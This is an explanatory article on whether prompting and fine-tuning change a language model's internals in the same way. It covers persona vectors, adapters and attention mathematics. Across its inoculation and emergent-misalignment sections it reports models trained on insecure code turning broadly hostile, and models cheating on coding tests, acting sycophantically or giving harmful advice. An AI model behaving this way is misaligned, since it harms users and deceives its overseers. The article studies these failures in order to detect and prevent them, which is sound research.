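# Prompting versus fine-tuning: what changing only the prompt can show about a language model's internal structure

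## Two ways to change a model's behaviour, and how their effects inside it are compared

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and repeats. Its output depends on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. The model's behaviour can therefore be changed by changing the text, which is prompting, or by changing the weights through further training, which is fine-tuning. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* ranks prompting lowest in both effort and effect, direct edits to the model's internal state in the middle, and training highest.

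Researchers also use prompting to study the model itself. They hold the weights fixed, vary the instructions and record how the model's internal activations change. If prompting and training produce the same behaviour through the same internal mechanism, researchers can use these experiments to study what training does without training a model. Otherwise, the experiments may reveal little more than how a model reacts to instructions.

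### An anxious model, made twice

The persona-curvature project used Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. It trained one variant of the model for each of 134 personality traits, and also gave the original model written instructions for each trait. Anthropic's model Claude compiled the project's record, the persona-curvature wiki (2026), from the project's files, so its numbers have not been peer reviewed.

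One of the traits is insecurity. Its instructions, printed in full on the persona-curvature wiki's *Insecure* page, begin "You are someone who cannot fully trust your own worth". They describe someone who scans conversations for disapproval, over-explains, fishes for reassurance, and either shrinks or turns defensive under pressure. The last paragraph tells the model to leave the rest of its character unchanged.

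To get the prompted version, the researcher puts these paragraphs in front of the user's question, as a system prompt. Text placed there can change how anxious a model sounds. *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote first-person passages about things that made the narrator anxious. Several models then completed an anxiety questionnaire, rating statements such as "I feel agonized over my problems", with an anxious passage, a neutral passage or nothing placed before the statements. The anxious passages changed the models' scores predictably.

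For the trained version, the project prepared 445 pairs of replies to ordinary questions, with one reply in each pair showing the insecure character, and trained the model to favour that reply. This took 13 updates to the weights and about eight minutes on one graphics processor. The trained model no longer needed the paragraphs in its prompt to show the insecure character. Asked what to do when a colleague takes credit for your work in front of your manager, it replied that it had been in similar situations, that it still felt hurt, and that it had tried to stay calm, but "I'm not sure if that's the best approach".

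### Weights, activations and adapters

To process a text, Qwen3.5-4B first turns each token into a vector, a list of 2,560 numbers, which then passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes something from this vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and each token has its own. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. The model uses the same weights for every text but computes new activations for each token of each text.

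A system prompt adds tokens before the question and leaves the weights unchanged. Activations at later tokens depend on earlier tokens, so the residual stream at the reply changes. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the same question produces different activations even without a system prompt.

Researchers often fine-tune with an adapter, a small set of extra weights added alongside the original ones. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Instead of multiplying by a weight matrix W, the model multiplies by W + s·UV, where U and V are two thin matrices that training adjusts and s is a fixed scale. W never changes. A matrix with 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns has about 6.6 million entries, while U and V at rank 64 (the rank that persona-curvature used) have 327,680 in total, or 5% as many. More usefully for an experimenter, the adapter can be switched off. Removing the UV term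 restores the original model exactly, so any difference between runs with and without it comes from the training.

### Two uses of a constitution

The project calls its trait descriptions constitutions. In AI development, a constitution is any written description of the character or values a model should have, and the length varies a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the project's constitutions to a fixed brief, and each is 120 to 200 words long, not counting a standard closing paragraph, according to the persona-curvature wiki's *Constitution generation* page. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, by contrast, is a long prose document about ethics, safety, helpfulness and Claude's nature.

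A developer can put a document such as a constitution in the prompt, so that the model has it available while answering. The developer can also use it to make training data, either by having a model write replies that follow the document or by grading replies against it. The trained model can then answer without the document in its prompt. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write Anthropic's constitution, drew this distinction in a talk at Yale Law School, where he spoke for himself. He said a constitution can serve as instructions "akin to a system prompt", but he thought its use in creating and grading training data was more important. This fits the preface to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which says the document "plays a crucial role in our training process". The document also warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

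One pipeline can use both prompting and fine-tuning. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the recipe that persona-curvature later followed. It uses about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including a "remorseful" one that over-apologises and constantly seeks reassurance. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the statements in its system prompt and answered a set of questions in character. The student, a smaller model, answered the same questions without the statements. The student was then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which made the teacher's replies (preferred) more probable relative to the student's own (rejected). In a second stage, the student trained on its own reflections and on conversations with itself. The persona-curvature comparisons between prompts and adapters use only first-stage adapters.

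The student in this recipe learns to behave, without a prompt, somewhat as another model behaves with one. This makes it natural to compare prompting with training, but the two don't start from quite the same content. The student imitates the teacher's interpretation of the constitution, which may differ from its own. The training data can also drift from the document. The constitution describes a speaker who doubts himself, but according to the project's notes on the insecure training pairs, the preferred replies often turn the worry on the user, hinting at social missteps or asking whether someone found the user unreasonable. The pairs therefore partly reward making other people doubt themselves. A gap between the prompted and the trained model could come from this difference in content as easily as from any difference between prompts and weights.

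### The basic experiment

The persona-curvature wiki's *Activation-space analyses* page describes a typical comparison, which the project ran on 5 September 2026. The project drew 64 questions at random from its pool of 445 and used the same 64 throughout. First, the original model answered each question with no system prompt, in at most 96 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token so that chance didn't affect the wording. The project then passed each question and its reply through the model again and recorded the residual stream at every layer. It averaged these vectors over the tokens of the reply, and then over the 64 questions, to get one baseline vector per layer.

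The project then put a constitution in the system prompt and repeated the process with the same weights and questions. Each version of the constitution was one prompt condition, and there were 134. Subtracting the baseline from a condition's average gives the change associated with that constitution. Running all 134 conditions took 47 minutes on a single processor.

Every result in this design depends on which layer is measured and which tokens are averaged. The project chose layer 16, halfway up the model, as its main layer in advance, so that it could not later pick the layer with the most favourable result. It averaged over the tokens of the reply, but the wording of replies differs between conditions, so this average partly reflects what the model happened to write. The project therefore took a second average over the tokens of the user's question, which are the same in every condition.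 Both averages exclude the tokens of the constitution.

To check for noise, the project computed each shift separately from the first 32 questions and the last 32. For the prompts, the two shifts pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement), so 64 questions are enough to give a stable vector, at least for questions of this kind. However, the adapters were trained on the same pool, so the experiment measures them on questions used in their training.

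### Writing the comparison down

Let h(w, s, q) be the average activation over the reply, at the chosen layer, when a model with weights w answers question q after system prompt s. Write W for all the original weights together, W′ for the fine-tuned ones, c for the constitution and ∅ for no system prompt. The prompt shift P and the training shift A are then:

P = mean over q of h(W, c, q) − mean over q of h(W, ∅, q)

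A = mean over q of h(W′, ∅, q) − mean over q of h(W, ∅, q)

P and A have the same second term. Only the text changes in P, and only the weights change in A. The persona-curvature wiki's *What the adapters do to activations* page defines its two shifts this way for each of the 134 traits.

P and A are both vectors, so they have a length and a direction. The length, |P| or |A|, is how far the average activation moved. The cosine measures how well the directions agree:

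cos(P, A) = (A·P) / (|A| |P|)

Here A·P is the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The cosine is 1 when both point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A third quantity takes in length as well, the fraction of P that A delivers:

delivered fraction = (A·P) / |P|²

This is how far A travels along P's direction, as a share of P's own length. It equals the cosine multiplied by |A|/|P|.

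Suppose a model has only three numbers in its residual stream, and let P = (3, 4, 0) and A = (3, 0, 4). Both vectors have length 5, since 9 + 16 = 25, so training moved the model as far as the prompt did, but in a different direction. Comparing only their lengths would miss this difference. The dot product is 3×3 + 4×0 + 0×4 = 9, so the cosine and the delivered fraction are both 9/25 = 0.36. The vectors are about 69 degrees apart, and most of A is perpendicular to P.

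The cosine and the fraction are equal here only because A and P have the same length. Doubling A to (6, 0, 8) leaves the cosine at 0.36 but raises the fraction to 0.72. If A is instead (1.5, 2, 0), half of P, the cosine is 1 and the fraction is 0.5. A delivered fraction of 0.6 could therefore mean a short move in exactly the prompt's direction or a long one mostly perpendicular to it, and a reader needs the cosine or the lengths to tell which.

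A real residual stream has far more than three dimensions, so a lower cosine can count as high. Two random directions in 2,560 dimensions will usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.36 would be very far from chance. That similarity still might not be related to insecurity, because every constitution could push the activations partly the same way, whatever trait it describes, and so could every adapter. Researchers estimate this shared shift by averaging the shifts of all the traits, and they subtract it to check whether the insecure prompt matches the insecure adapter in particular.

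### What it means for a model to "have" a direction

Someone who finds a vector like P might conclude that the model "has" a direction for insecurity. That conclusion can mean three things, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

It can mean that the property is readable, so that someone who sees only the activations can tell whether it is present or how strong it is. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) applies this approach to the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions that includes emotional stability. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B filled in a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 characters from films, games and other fiction, which gave each character a score on every dimension. The study then looked for linear directions in the activations that correlate with those scores.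 A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but later layers may not use it.

It can also mean that the model uses the direction to produce behaviour, which only an intervention can show. In steering, the researcher adds the vector to the activations while the model generates text and checks whether the replies change. In patching, the researcher copies activations from one run into another. In Anthropic's *assistant axis* research, a system prompt cast Llama 3.3 70B as an eco-extremist, and the user asked which tactics had worked against businesses. Steering along a direction that represents the ordinary assistant character turned a harmful answer into a constructive one. The persona-curvature comparison of P and A included no such test. According to the method notes to the persona-curvature wiki's *Activation-space analyses*, those runs measured no behaviour,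 so a delivered fraction from them describes vectors, not what the model wrote.

Finally, it can mean that the direction is reachable, in that some input moves the model's activations along it. A prompt shift by itself establishes only this, which is a weak result because the subtraction gives a vector P for any text, even a paragraph about gardening in the system prompt. A direction can also be used without being reachable, since steering can push activations to places where no prompt would take them.

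### Three views of the comparison

Researchers could interpret a resemblance between P and A, or the lack of one, in three ways. The first is that prompts and training move a model along the same internal directions, so a vector obtained by prompting alone (a "persona vector", when it represents a character trait) also describes what fine-tuning changes. The second is that prompts and weight changes work differently inside the model, even when they produce similar replies, because a prompt supplies text for the model to draw on while training alters the computation itself. The third is that the comparison mostly detects the instructions in the prompt and the wording they bring out, and would give much the same result whether or not the model had any lasting structure for the trait.

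## The case that prompts and training use the same internal directions

The first view starts from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, much of it by or about people. Suppose a story says that Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, the model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pre-training therefore leaves a model able to simulate many characters, or personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to.

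On this account, a system prompt and a fine-tuning run do much the same job. One way to write the idea down is to treat the reply as a mixture over the characters k that the model could be playing:

p(reply | text) = sum over k of p(k | text) × p(reply | k, text)

A system prompt changes how probable each character is by adding text, while fine-tuning changes those probabilities for the same text by changing the weights. In its strongest form, the view holds that fine-tuning only makes one selection among the characters permanent and leaves the characters themselves unchanged. Some prompt should then reach nearly anything that fine-tuning can, which would make prompts a quick way to map the possibilities. The persona-curvature project ran its 134 prompts in 47 minutes. It also trained an adapter for each of the 134 traits, which took about 18 hours, excluding data preparation, if every adapter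 took as long as the insecure one.

The same formula can explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in general. For example, models trained to write insecure code may start saying they want to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would have written the training replies. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the Assistant is malicious, and suppose a malicious programmer would plant a given vulnerability half the time and an honest one 0.5% of the time. One such reply multiplies the odds by 100, to about even. These numbers are invented, and training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the example shows how training on insecure code could make a model more likely to portray the Assistant as malicious in general.

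Marks and colleagues hold a milder version of the view. They say later training refines the Assistant as well as selecting it, that some internal representations are new after training, and that they don't know how complete their account is. They also warn of a streetlight effect, because representations that survive from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones. If so, the published evidence would make reuse look more common than it is.

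### Persona vectors

The main evidence comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a way to turn a trait description into a direction. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, follow the method closely. For a trait such as "evil", they write instructions that call for the trait and instructions that suppress it. The model answers 20 questions under each of five phrasings, which gives 100 replies for a persona. A second model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard replies that fail on either. They average the residual stream over the tokens of each remaining reply, at one layer, and subtract one group's mean from the other's:

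v = mean of h over replies with the trait − mean of h over replies without it

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses the same difference of means for 53 traits. The resulting vector v is closely related to the prompt shift P. If the questions are the same and no replies are dropped, v equals P for the instruction calling for the trait minus P for the instruction suppressing it. Effects common to both instructions, such as that of having any system prompt at all, cancel out. The judging step also ties v to replies that show the trait, whereas P includes every reply, even those that don't follow the instruction.

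Chen and colleagues then used vectors made this way to study fine-tuned models. Marks and colleagues report that Chen's team found that vectors for traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate can cause the corresponding behaviour. System prompts, examples in the conversation and training data can all move a model up or down these vectors. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what counts as an individual in a language model, the vectors can be used to predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. The method doesn't guarantee this, because the vectors come from prompts alone. Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that developers also use the vectors to filter out unsafe training data. This filtering depends on the prompts having revealed something about what the data would teach.

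A correlation between movement along a persona vector and a trait is good evidence that prompts and training have something in common, but it can't show that training mostly moves the model along that vector. Suppose the persona vector v is (1, 0, 0), and three fine-tuned models have training shifts of (1, 5, 0), (2, 0, 7) and (3, 6, 6). Their movement along v is 1, 2 and 3. If their trait scores also rise in equal steps, movement along v predicts the trait perfectly. But the cosines between the shifts and v are only about 0.20, 0.27 and 0.33, so most of each shift is in other directions.

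*Neural Transparency* (2025) separately supports the prompting half of the case. A language model wrote system prompts that asked for a trait at five levels of strength, with five prompts per level, and the persona scores rose linearly with the level. However, the study compared the scores with the level requested in the prompt, not with how strongly the replies showed the trait, so a vector that responded only to the wording of the instructions could pass the same test.

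*Where is the Mind?* argues that fine-tuning and steering can be the same operation. Some fine-tuning methods can in effect add a constant vector b to the residual stream, and if b is a multiple of a persona vector, b = αv, this is the same as steering with v. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) has results on whether real training behaves like this. It compares LoRA with a simpler "shift adapter", which learns one constant vector and adds it for every input. On models without instruction tuning, the shift adapter scored 0.748, a rank-8 LoRA 0.743 and the unmodified model 0.592. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, the part of the LoRA's effect common to all inputs had a cosine of 0.64 with the shift adapter's vector, compared with 0.06 for a LoRA with random weights.

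So adding a constant vector can account for much of what a small adapter achieves. However, the study tested tasks, not character traits, and both vectors came from training. It also found that even the random LoRA shifted different inputs in fairly similar directions (a mean cosine of 0.66 with its own common component, against 0.84 for the trained one), so some of the uniformity comes from how adapters behave regardless of training.

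*Personality Vector* (2025) compared prompting and training directly by giving a personality questionnaire to a prompted Llama model and to a version fine-tuned for personality. At every layer, the cosine between the two models' hidden states was above 0.90. It could be this high even if prompting and training changed the model in different directions, because it compares full activations rather than changes from the original model. Two models with the same origin, reading the same questionnaire, already have most of their activations in common. For example, if the original activation is (10, 0, 0), the prompted one is (10, 3, 0) and the trained one is (10, 0, 3), the prompted and trained activations have a cosine of 100/109, or 0.92, even though the two changes are at right angles.

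### Where the directions come from

If training selects among characters from pre-training, the directions should exist before anyone trains the model as an assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this with OLMo-3-7B, which has public checkpoints from throughout pre-training. An early checkpoint doesn't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex in the third person and had the model continue the text. They could extract working persona vectors after 0.22% of pre-training. Adding these early vectors to the finished chat model's activations also made it show more of the corresponding trait.

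They conclude that post-training inherits directions formed in pre-training. But the earliest vectors have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training, an angle of more than 70 degrees. If a vector that far off can still steer the model, successful steering is weak evidence that two directions are the same. Timing also varied widely by trait. The vector for evil reached its full effect early, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. Different ways of eliciting a persona all gave vectors that worked, but each brought out different facets of it, so the direction found for a trait depends partly on the prompts used to find it.

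In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of characters to find where the trained Assistant sits among them. They listed 275 roles, from editor and jester to hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. Three models answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role from each model. A judge removed replies that didn't fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for that role. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variation among roles.

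The direction with the most variation ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as consultant and reviewer. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, the default Assistant was 0.03 from one end of this direction. On the next nine directions, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's mean activation minus the mean of the role vectors. Steering away from the Assistant end made models more likely to take on other identities fully.

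This fits the first view well, because the roles came from prompts and the default character came from training, yet both lie in the same space. The default's position also depends on context. Emotional conversations, and conversations in which users pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, moved the model away from the Assistant end without any instruction to change character. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely tethers a model to its region of persona space. If so, fine-tuning sets a default that later text can override, rather than permanently selecting a character.

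They also found nearly the same main directions in the pre-trained version of one of their models, Gemma 2 27B. For that test, they ran the chat version's replies through the pre-trained version, so some of the agreement may come from both versions processing the same text. The persona directions also explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat replies, so two models could agree closely on these directions and still differ in most of what they compute.

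Further evidence comes from models' weights. In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran small sets of persona-specific text through models and recorded which parts responded. They used these statistics to choose which weights to keep and masked the rest, without any training. The remaining subnetworks expressed their personas more strongly than comparison methods that rely on outside knowledge such as prompts. For opposite traits, such as introversion and extraversion, they looked for the weights that accounted for the difference. This supports the claim that the material for many personas is already in the weights. However, masking is a third way of selecting a persona, and a prompted model uses all its weights. The result would bear more directly on prompting if system prompts were shown to work through the same subnetworks.

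### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, a prompt seems to produce behaviour that would otherwise require a change in the weights. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems that they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits. The researchers then repeated the training with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" on every example, and removed the prompt for testing. The new model answered in English, though still often in capitals.

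The method also reduced emergent misalignment. When "You are a malicious, evil assistant" preceded the training examples, models still learned to write insecure code but showed far less general hostility. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites 2025 results in which inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning, and says Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude.

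Tan and colleagues explain the effect by how surprising the training data is. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the training replies. For a token whose current probability is p, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1. The instruction already makes Spanish likely, so training has little left to correct. The instruction doesn't make capital letters more likely, so training still has to change the weights to produce them.

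*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that fits this explanation: the more strongly a prompt brought out an unwanted behaviour before training, the better it tended to prevent the model from learning that behaviour. The correlation was 0.57 for test-cheating code, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Tan and colleagues created a new association by training a model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Afterwards, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish about as well as the explicit instruction did. A similar experiment with Alice and capital letters gave a weaker effect.

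If we treat the model as a mixture of characters, a prompt can block the lesson in two ways. Marks and colleagues say that a request for insecure code makes insecure code innocent. An honest programmer and a malicious one would both comply, so the odds that the Assistant is malicious stay at 1 to 99. Alternatively, the prompt may already make the model play the malicious character, so training would not strengthen that persona. In a comment under *Inoculation prompting*, a blog post on the technique, a member of the project said the team had started with a theory about changing the instructions to match the behaviour, but now thought the prompt worked by making the model behave worse than the training data. This second explanation better suits a prompt like "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which doesn't make insecure code innocent.

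Either way, the prompt appears to stand in for a change to the weights, but this doesn't show that the two act on the same internal direction. The push on the weights depends on the probabilities the model gives to the training replies, so a prompt that produced those probabilities through a completely different mechanism would reduce the push just as much. Showing that a prompt and a weight change share a direction would require measuring the activations, because inoculation can only show that their effects on the output are interchangeable.

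### A trait tied to its prompt

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, give another, less interesting explanation. A model trained with a fixed prompt may learn the trait in full but attach it to that prompt, which they call conditionalization. A test without the prompt would then find little of the trait. If so, any fixed prompt should have this effect, whatever it says.

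They tried irrelevant prompts, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise", in replications of seven earlier set-ups. In one, where the model learned pairs of traits such as writing in French and being playful, irrelevant prompts partly or fully suppressed some traits. In the insecure-code experiment, one irrelevant prompt substantially reduced emergent misalignment. They also replaced the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings, so that the model could not rely on fixed wording. With the rephrasings, inoculation no longer reduced emergent misalignment in the insecure-code experiment, and it lost most of its effect in another set-up, which used examples of gaming an evaluation.

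Conditionalization alone can't explain other results, in which the content of the prompt mattered a lot. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts didn't suppress either trait. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo prompt, worded much like their successful prompt about insecure code but without the insecurity, and it failed to prevent emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues also found that unrelated instructions worked much worse than relevant ones. Riché and Warncke conclude that conditionalization accounts for part of the effect in at least some set-ups, but that they can't say how much. Their experiments used one random seed per data point, and weaker models than some of the original experiments.

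Wichers and colleagues report a result that the surprise explanation doesn't easily account for. Before training, none of their prompts got the base version of Qwen 2 to cheat on coding tests, probably because it hadn't learned to follow instructions. Inoculation with those prompts still reduced cheating. The prompts can't have made the cheating unsurprising at the start, so the model must have learned to link them with cheating during training.

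Some prompts also bring the suppressed behaviour back. Tan and colleagues elicited general misalignment from inoculated models with the system prompt "You write secure code". *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained models with system prompts containing an invented "quarantine" token. Telling the model it was *not* in quarantine, or replacing the token with an English synonym, often still brought out the bad behaviour, though the strength varied widely between training runs. In the paper's assessment, the learned boundary follows the token more than its meaning.

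*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts that revived the suppressed behaviour more strongly also produced activations, just before the reply, that were closer to those under the original inoculation prompt. This supports conditionalization, since the weights seem to have stored the behaviour for use in one region of activation space. It also gives the first view some support, because what the training stored depends on where the prompt had put the activations. But the similarity is between two prompts in a trained model, so it doesn't show that training moves an unprompted model's activations to where the prompt would have put them.

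*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses an adapter in place of the prompt. If a weight change can replace the prompt, the effect can't depend on the prompt's wording. However, the inoculation prompts in the study would miss some of what training can reach. They often failed to produce the bad medical advice or the general misalignment that fine-tuning produces readily, perhaps because the original model refuses harmful requests. The best of ten rephrasings, which asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor", did somewhat better. The prompts were weak, as expected, in three set-ups chosen because prompts elicit the traits poorly.

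### Convergence among fine-tunes

Supporters of the first view can also point to internal similarities between fine-tuned models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. All three versions became broadly misaligned. Earlier work had found similar misalignment directions in models like these, and Haseeb and Tahir asked whether the same components produced them. They focused on attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens.

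For each fine-tuned model, they subtracted the average activation on aligned replies from the average on misaligned ones to get a direction. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations in that direction. Three of the 368 heads were among the five with the largest effect for all three models. Replacing each model's top five heads with the original model's versions reduced the share of misaligned replies from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing random heads from the same layers had much less effect. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable, since copying their outputs from one model into another restored 59% to 119% of their original effect on which replies the model preferred.

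This is causal evidence, although the replacement test used only nine prompts and all the reference replies came from the medical model. It shows that three training runs converged. The three had the same starting weights, the same kind of adapter and nearly the same training settings, so they may have converged because the same solution was easy to reach. Haseeb and Tahir didn't test a prompted model. An evil system prompt might act through the same three heads, or through other heads that draw on the prompt's tokens, which aren't there when the fine-tuned models answer. Three training shifts can have cosines near 1 with each other and still all be perpendicular to P.

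Whether training uses the same internal directions as prompting can depend on the training method. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) measured how much of the weight change from training on insecure code lay along a misalignment direction the model already had. With LoRA, the share was 3.7 times what chance would give. With full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, it was about 1.3 to 1.7 times, no higher than for harmless code. The best evidence that prompts and training use the same directions may therefore partly reflect how often researchers use adapters such as LoRA.

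A study of GPT-4o by Wang and colleagues (2025) gives more direct evidence of a link between prompts and training. According to Marks and colleagues, the study found an internal feature that was more active in emergently misaligned versions of the model and could amplify or suppress the misalignment. The same feature was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents, so text alone can activate something that fine-tuning also uses. But processing a villain's words is different from following an instruction to be a villain, and finding one shared feature isn't enough to tell how much of either change it accounts for. To find out, researchers have to measure P and A for the same trait in the same model, as the persona-curvature project did with a prompt and an adapter for each of its 134 traits.

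## The case that a prompt and a weight change work differently

On the second view, prompting and training can produce the same reply by different processes, just as 3 × 4 and 5 + 7 both make 12. An insecure constitution and an insecure adapter might both make a model apologise too much, but the prompt shift P could still be a poor predictor of the training shift A.

Most of the argument for this view comes from the mathematics of transformers and from models small enough to check that mathematics in detail. Full-size models provide less evidence, and most of it concerns question answering rather than character.

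### One prompt token in one attention layer

In a transformer, one token can affect another only through attention. To update a token, an attention head gives a score s_j to that token and to each earlier one, then turns the scores into weights A_j that add up to 1. Each token also supplies a vector v_j, known as its value, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values:

A_j = exp(s_j) / Z, where Z = sum over j of exp(s_j)

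o = sum over j of A_j v_j

Now put one more token in front, with score s₀ and value v. The total grows from Z to Z + exp(s₀), and the new token's share of the attention is α = exp(s₀) / (Z + exp(s₀)). The scores of the other tokens haven't changed, but the total is larger, so each old weight shrinks from A_j to (1 − α)A_j. The new output is:

o′ = (1 − α)o + αv

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) derived this formula in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* The extra token scales down the old output and adds its own vector. It doesn't change the relative attention among the other tokens, so a word that received three times as much attention as its neighbour still does. With several prompt tokens, the added part is a weighted sum of their values. A system prompt comes before the question, so its tokens can't attend to it and their values are the same whatever the user asks. The question only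 affects how much attention those tokens get.

Training can change the scores. Suppose a head reads two tokens for which exp(s) is 3 and 1, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and suppose their values are (4, 0) and (0, 4). The output is (3, 1). If fine-tuning reverses the two scores, the output becomes (1, 3). A prompt token can produce the same output without any training if its exp(s₀) is 4, which makes α equal to 0.5, and its value is (−1, 5).

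A second question has the same scores, but the two values are swapped. The fine-tuned head outputs (3, 1) and the prompted head outputs (0, 4). The outputs matched on the first question but differ here because training changed which token the head attends to most, while the prompt added the same vector as before.

### What a prefix couldn't learn

Petrov and colleagues used prefix-tuning to test the limits of prompting in small transformers. A written, or "hard", prompt consists of real tokens. A soft prompt replaces the tokens' vectors with vectors found by optimisation, which needn't correspond to any word. Prefix-tuning inserts such vectors at every layer. A prefix can imitate any written prompt, so any limit on what prefixes can do also applies to written prompts.

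The researchers trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits into ascending order, with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but prefix-tuning achieved 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first, and a prefix could not make it start with the largest.

Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. Petrov and colleagues trained another small model on four tasks at once: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each number and adding two. Nothing in its input showed which task to do, so it guessed. A suitable prefix raised its accuracy on any one of them to at least 90%. In a 40-layer version, a prefix produced a combination the model had not been trained on, sorting the numbers and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. A prefix reached only 1% accuracy on a task that needed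 a new skill, counting how often each number occurs. The size of the prefix doesn't explain the failure. In a four-layer model, a LoRA adapter learned the counting task to 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters stayed at 0%.

Petrov and colleagues suggest using prefixes as a diagnostic, because a model that fails a task after prefix-tuning probably lacks one of the skills the task requires. This is close to the first view, in which prompts select among things a model can already do. Their view differs on training, which in these experiments could do more than select among existing abilities.

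This limit may never apply to a trait like insecurity, because pre-training text is full of insecure people and a model hardly needs a new skill to imitate one. The sorting experiments therefore make it plausible that a prompt and an adapter differ in which behaviors they can produce, but they don't settle whether the two work differently when both produce the same behavior.

### Later layers

The formula describes one layer whose inputs stay the same. From the second layer on, the prompt changes those inputs. Let x_i be token i's vector as it enters the second layer without a prompt, and let μ be the vector that the prompt token adds in the first. Leaving out everything else in the layer, the vector with the prompt is x′_i = (1 − α_i)x_i + α_i μ. The second layer's attention score for tokens i and j is x_i · Hx_j, where H is a matrix of weights. Substituting x′ gives four terms:

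(1 − α_i)(1 − α_j) x_i · Hx_j + (1 − α_i)α_j x_i · Hμ + α_i(1 − α_j) μ · Hx_j + α_i α_j μ · Hμ

The third term depends on token j, so it can raise the score of some tokens relative to others. This is how a prompt changes relative attention after the first layer. For example, an insecure constitution could make later layers attend more to every word of criticism in the user's message. But a prompt can't change H, which determines how pairs of tokens match, while fine-tuning can.

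Real layers also contain a feedforward block, which transforms each token's vector separately and makes the prompt's effects harder to bound. Petrov and colleagues argue that prompting remains less expressive than full fine-tuning in deep models, but they mostly studied toy problems and left open how far these limits apply to large pretrained models.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved that prefix-tuning a single attention head can approximate any continuous function, and gave bounds on how long the prefix must be for a given precision. This is compatible with the same group's 2023 result, which it seems to contradict, because the 2024 proof depends on a head with suitable weights, which ordinary pre-training may not produce. A survey, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), also points out that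 Petrov and colleagues constructed the prefix without testing whether optimisation would find it.

Hsu and Lai (2026) go further in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, showing that soft prompts can make a single attention layer with random weights and no pre-training approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions. In their construction, the prompt contains all the information about the function, and the layer works like a classical statistical method that estimates an unknown value by averaging known values nearby.

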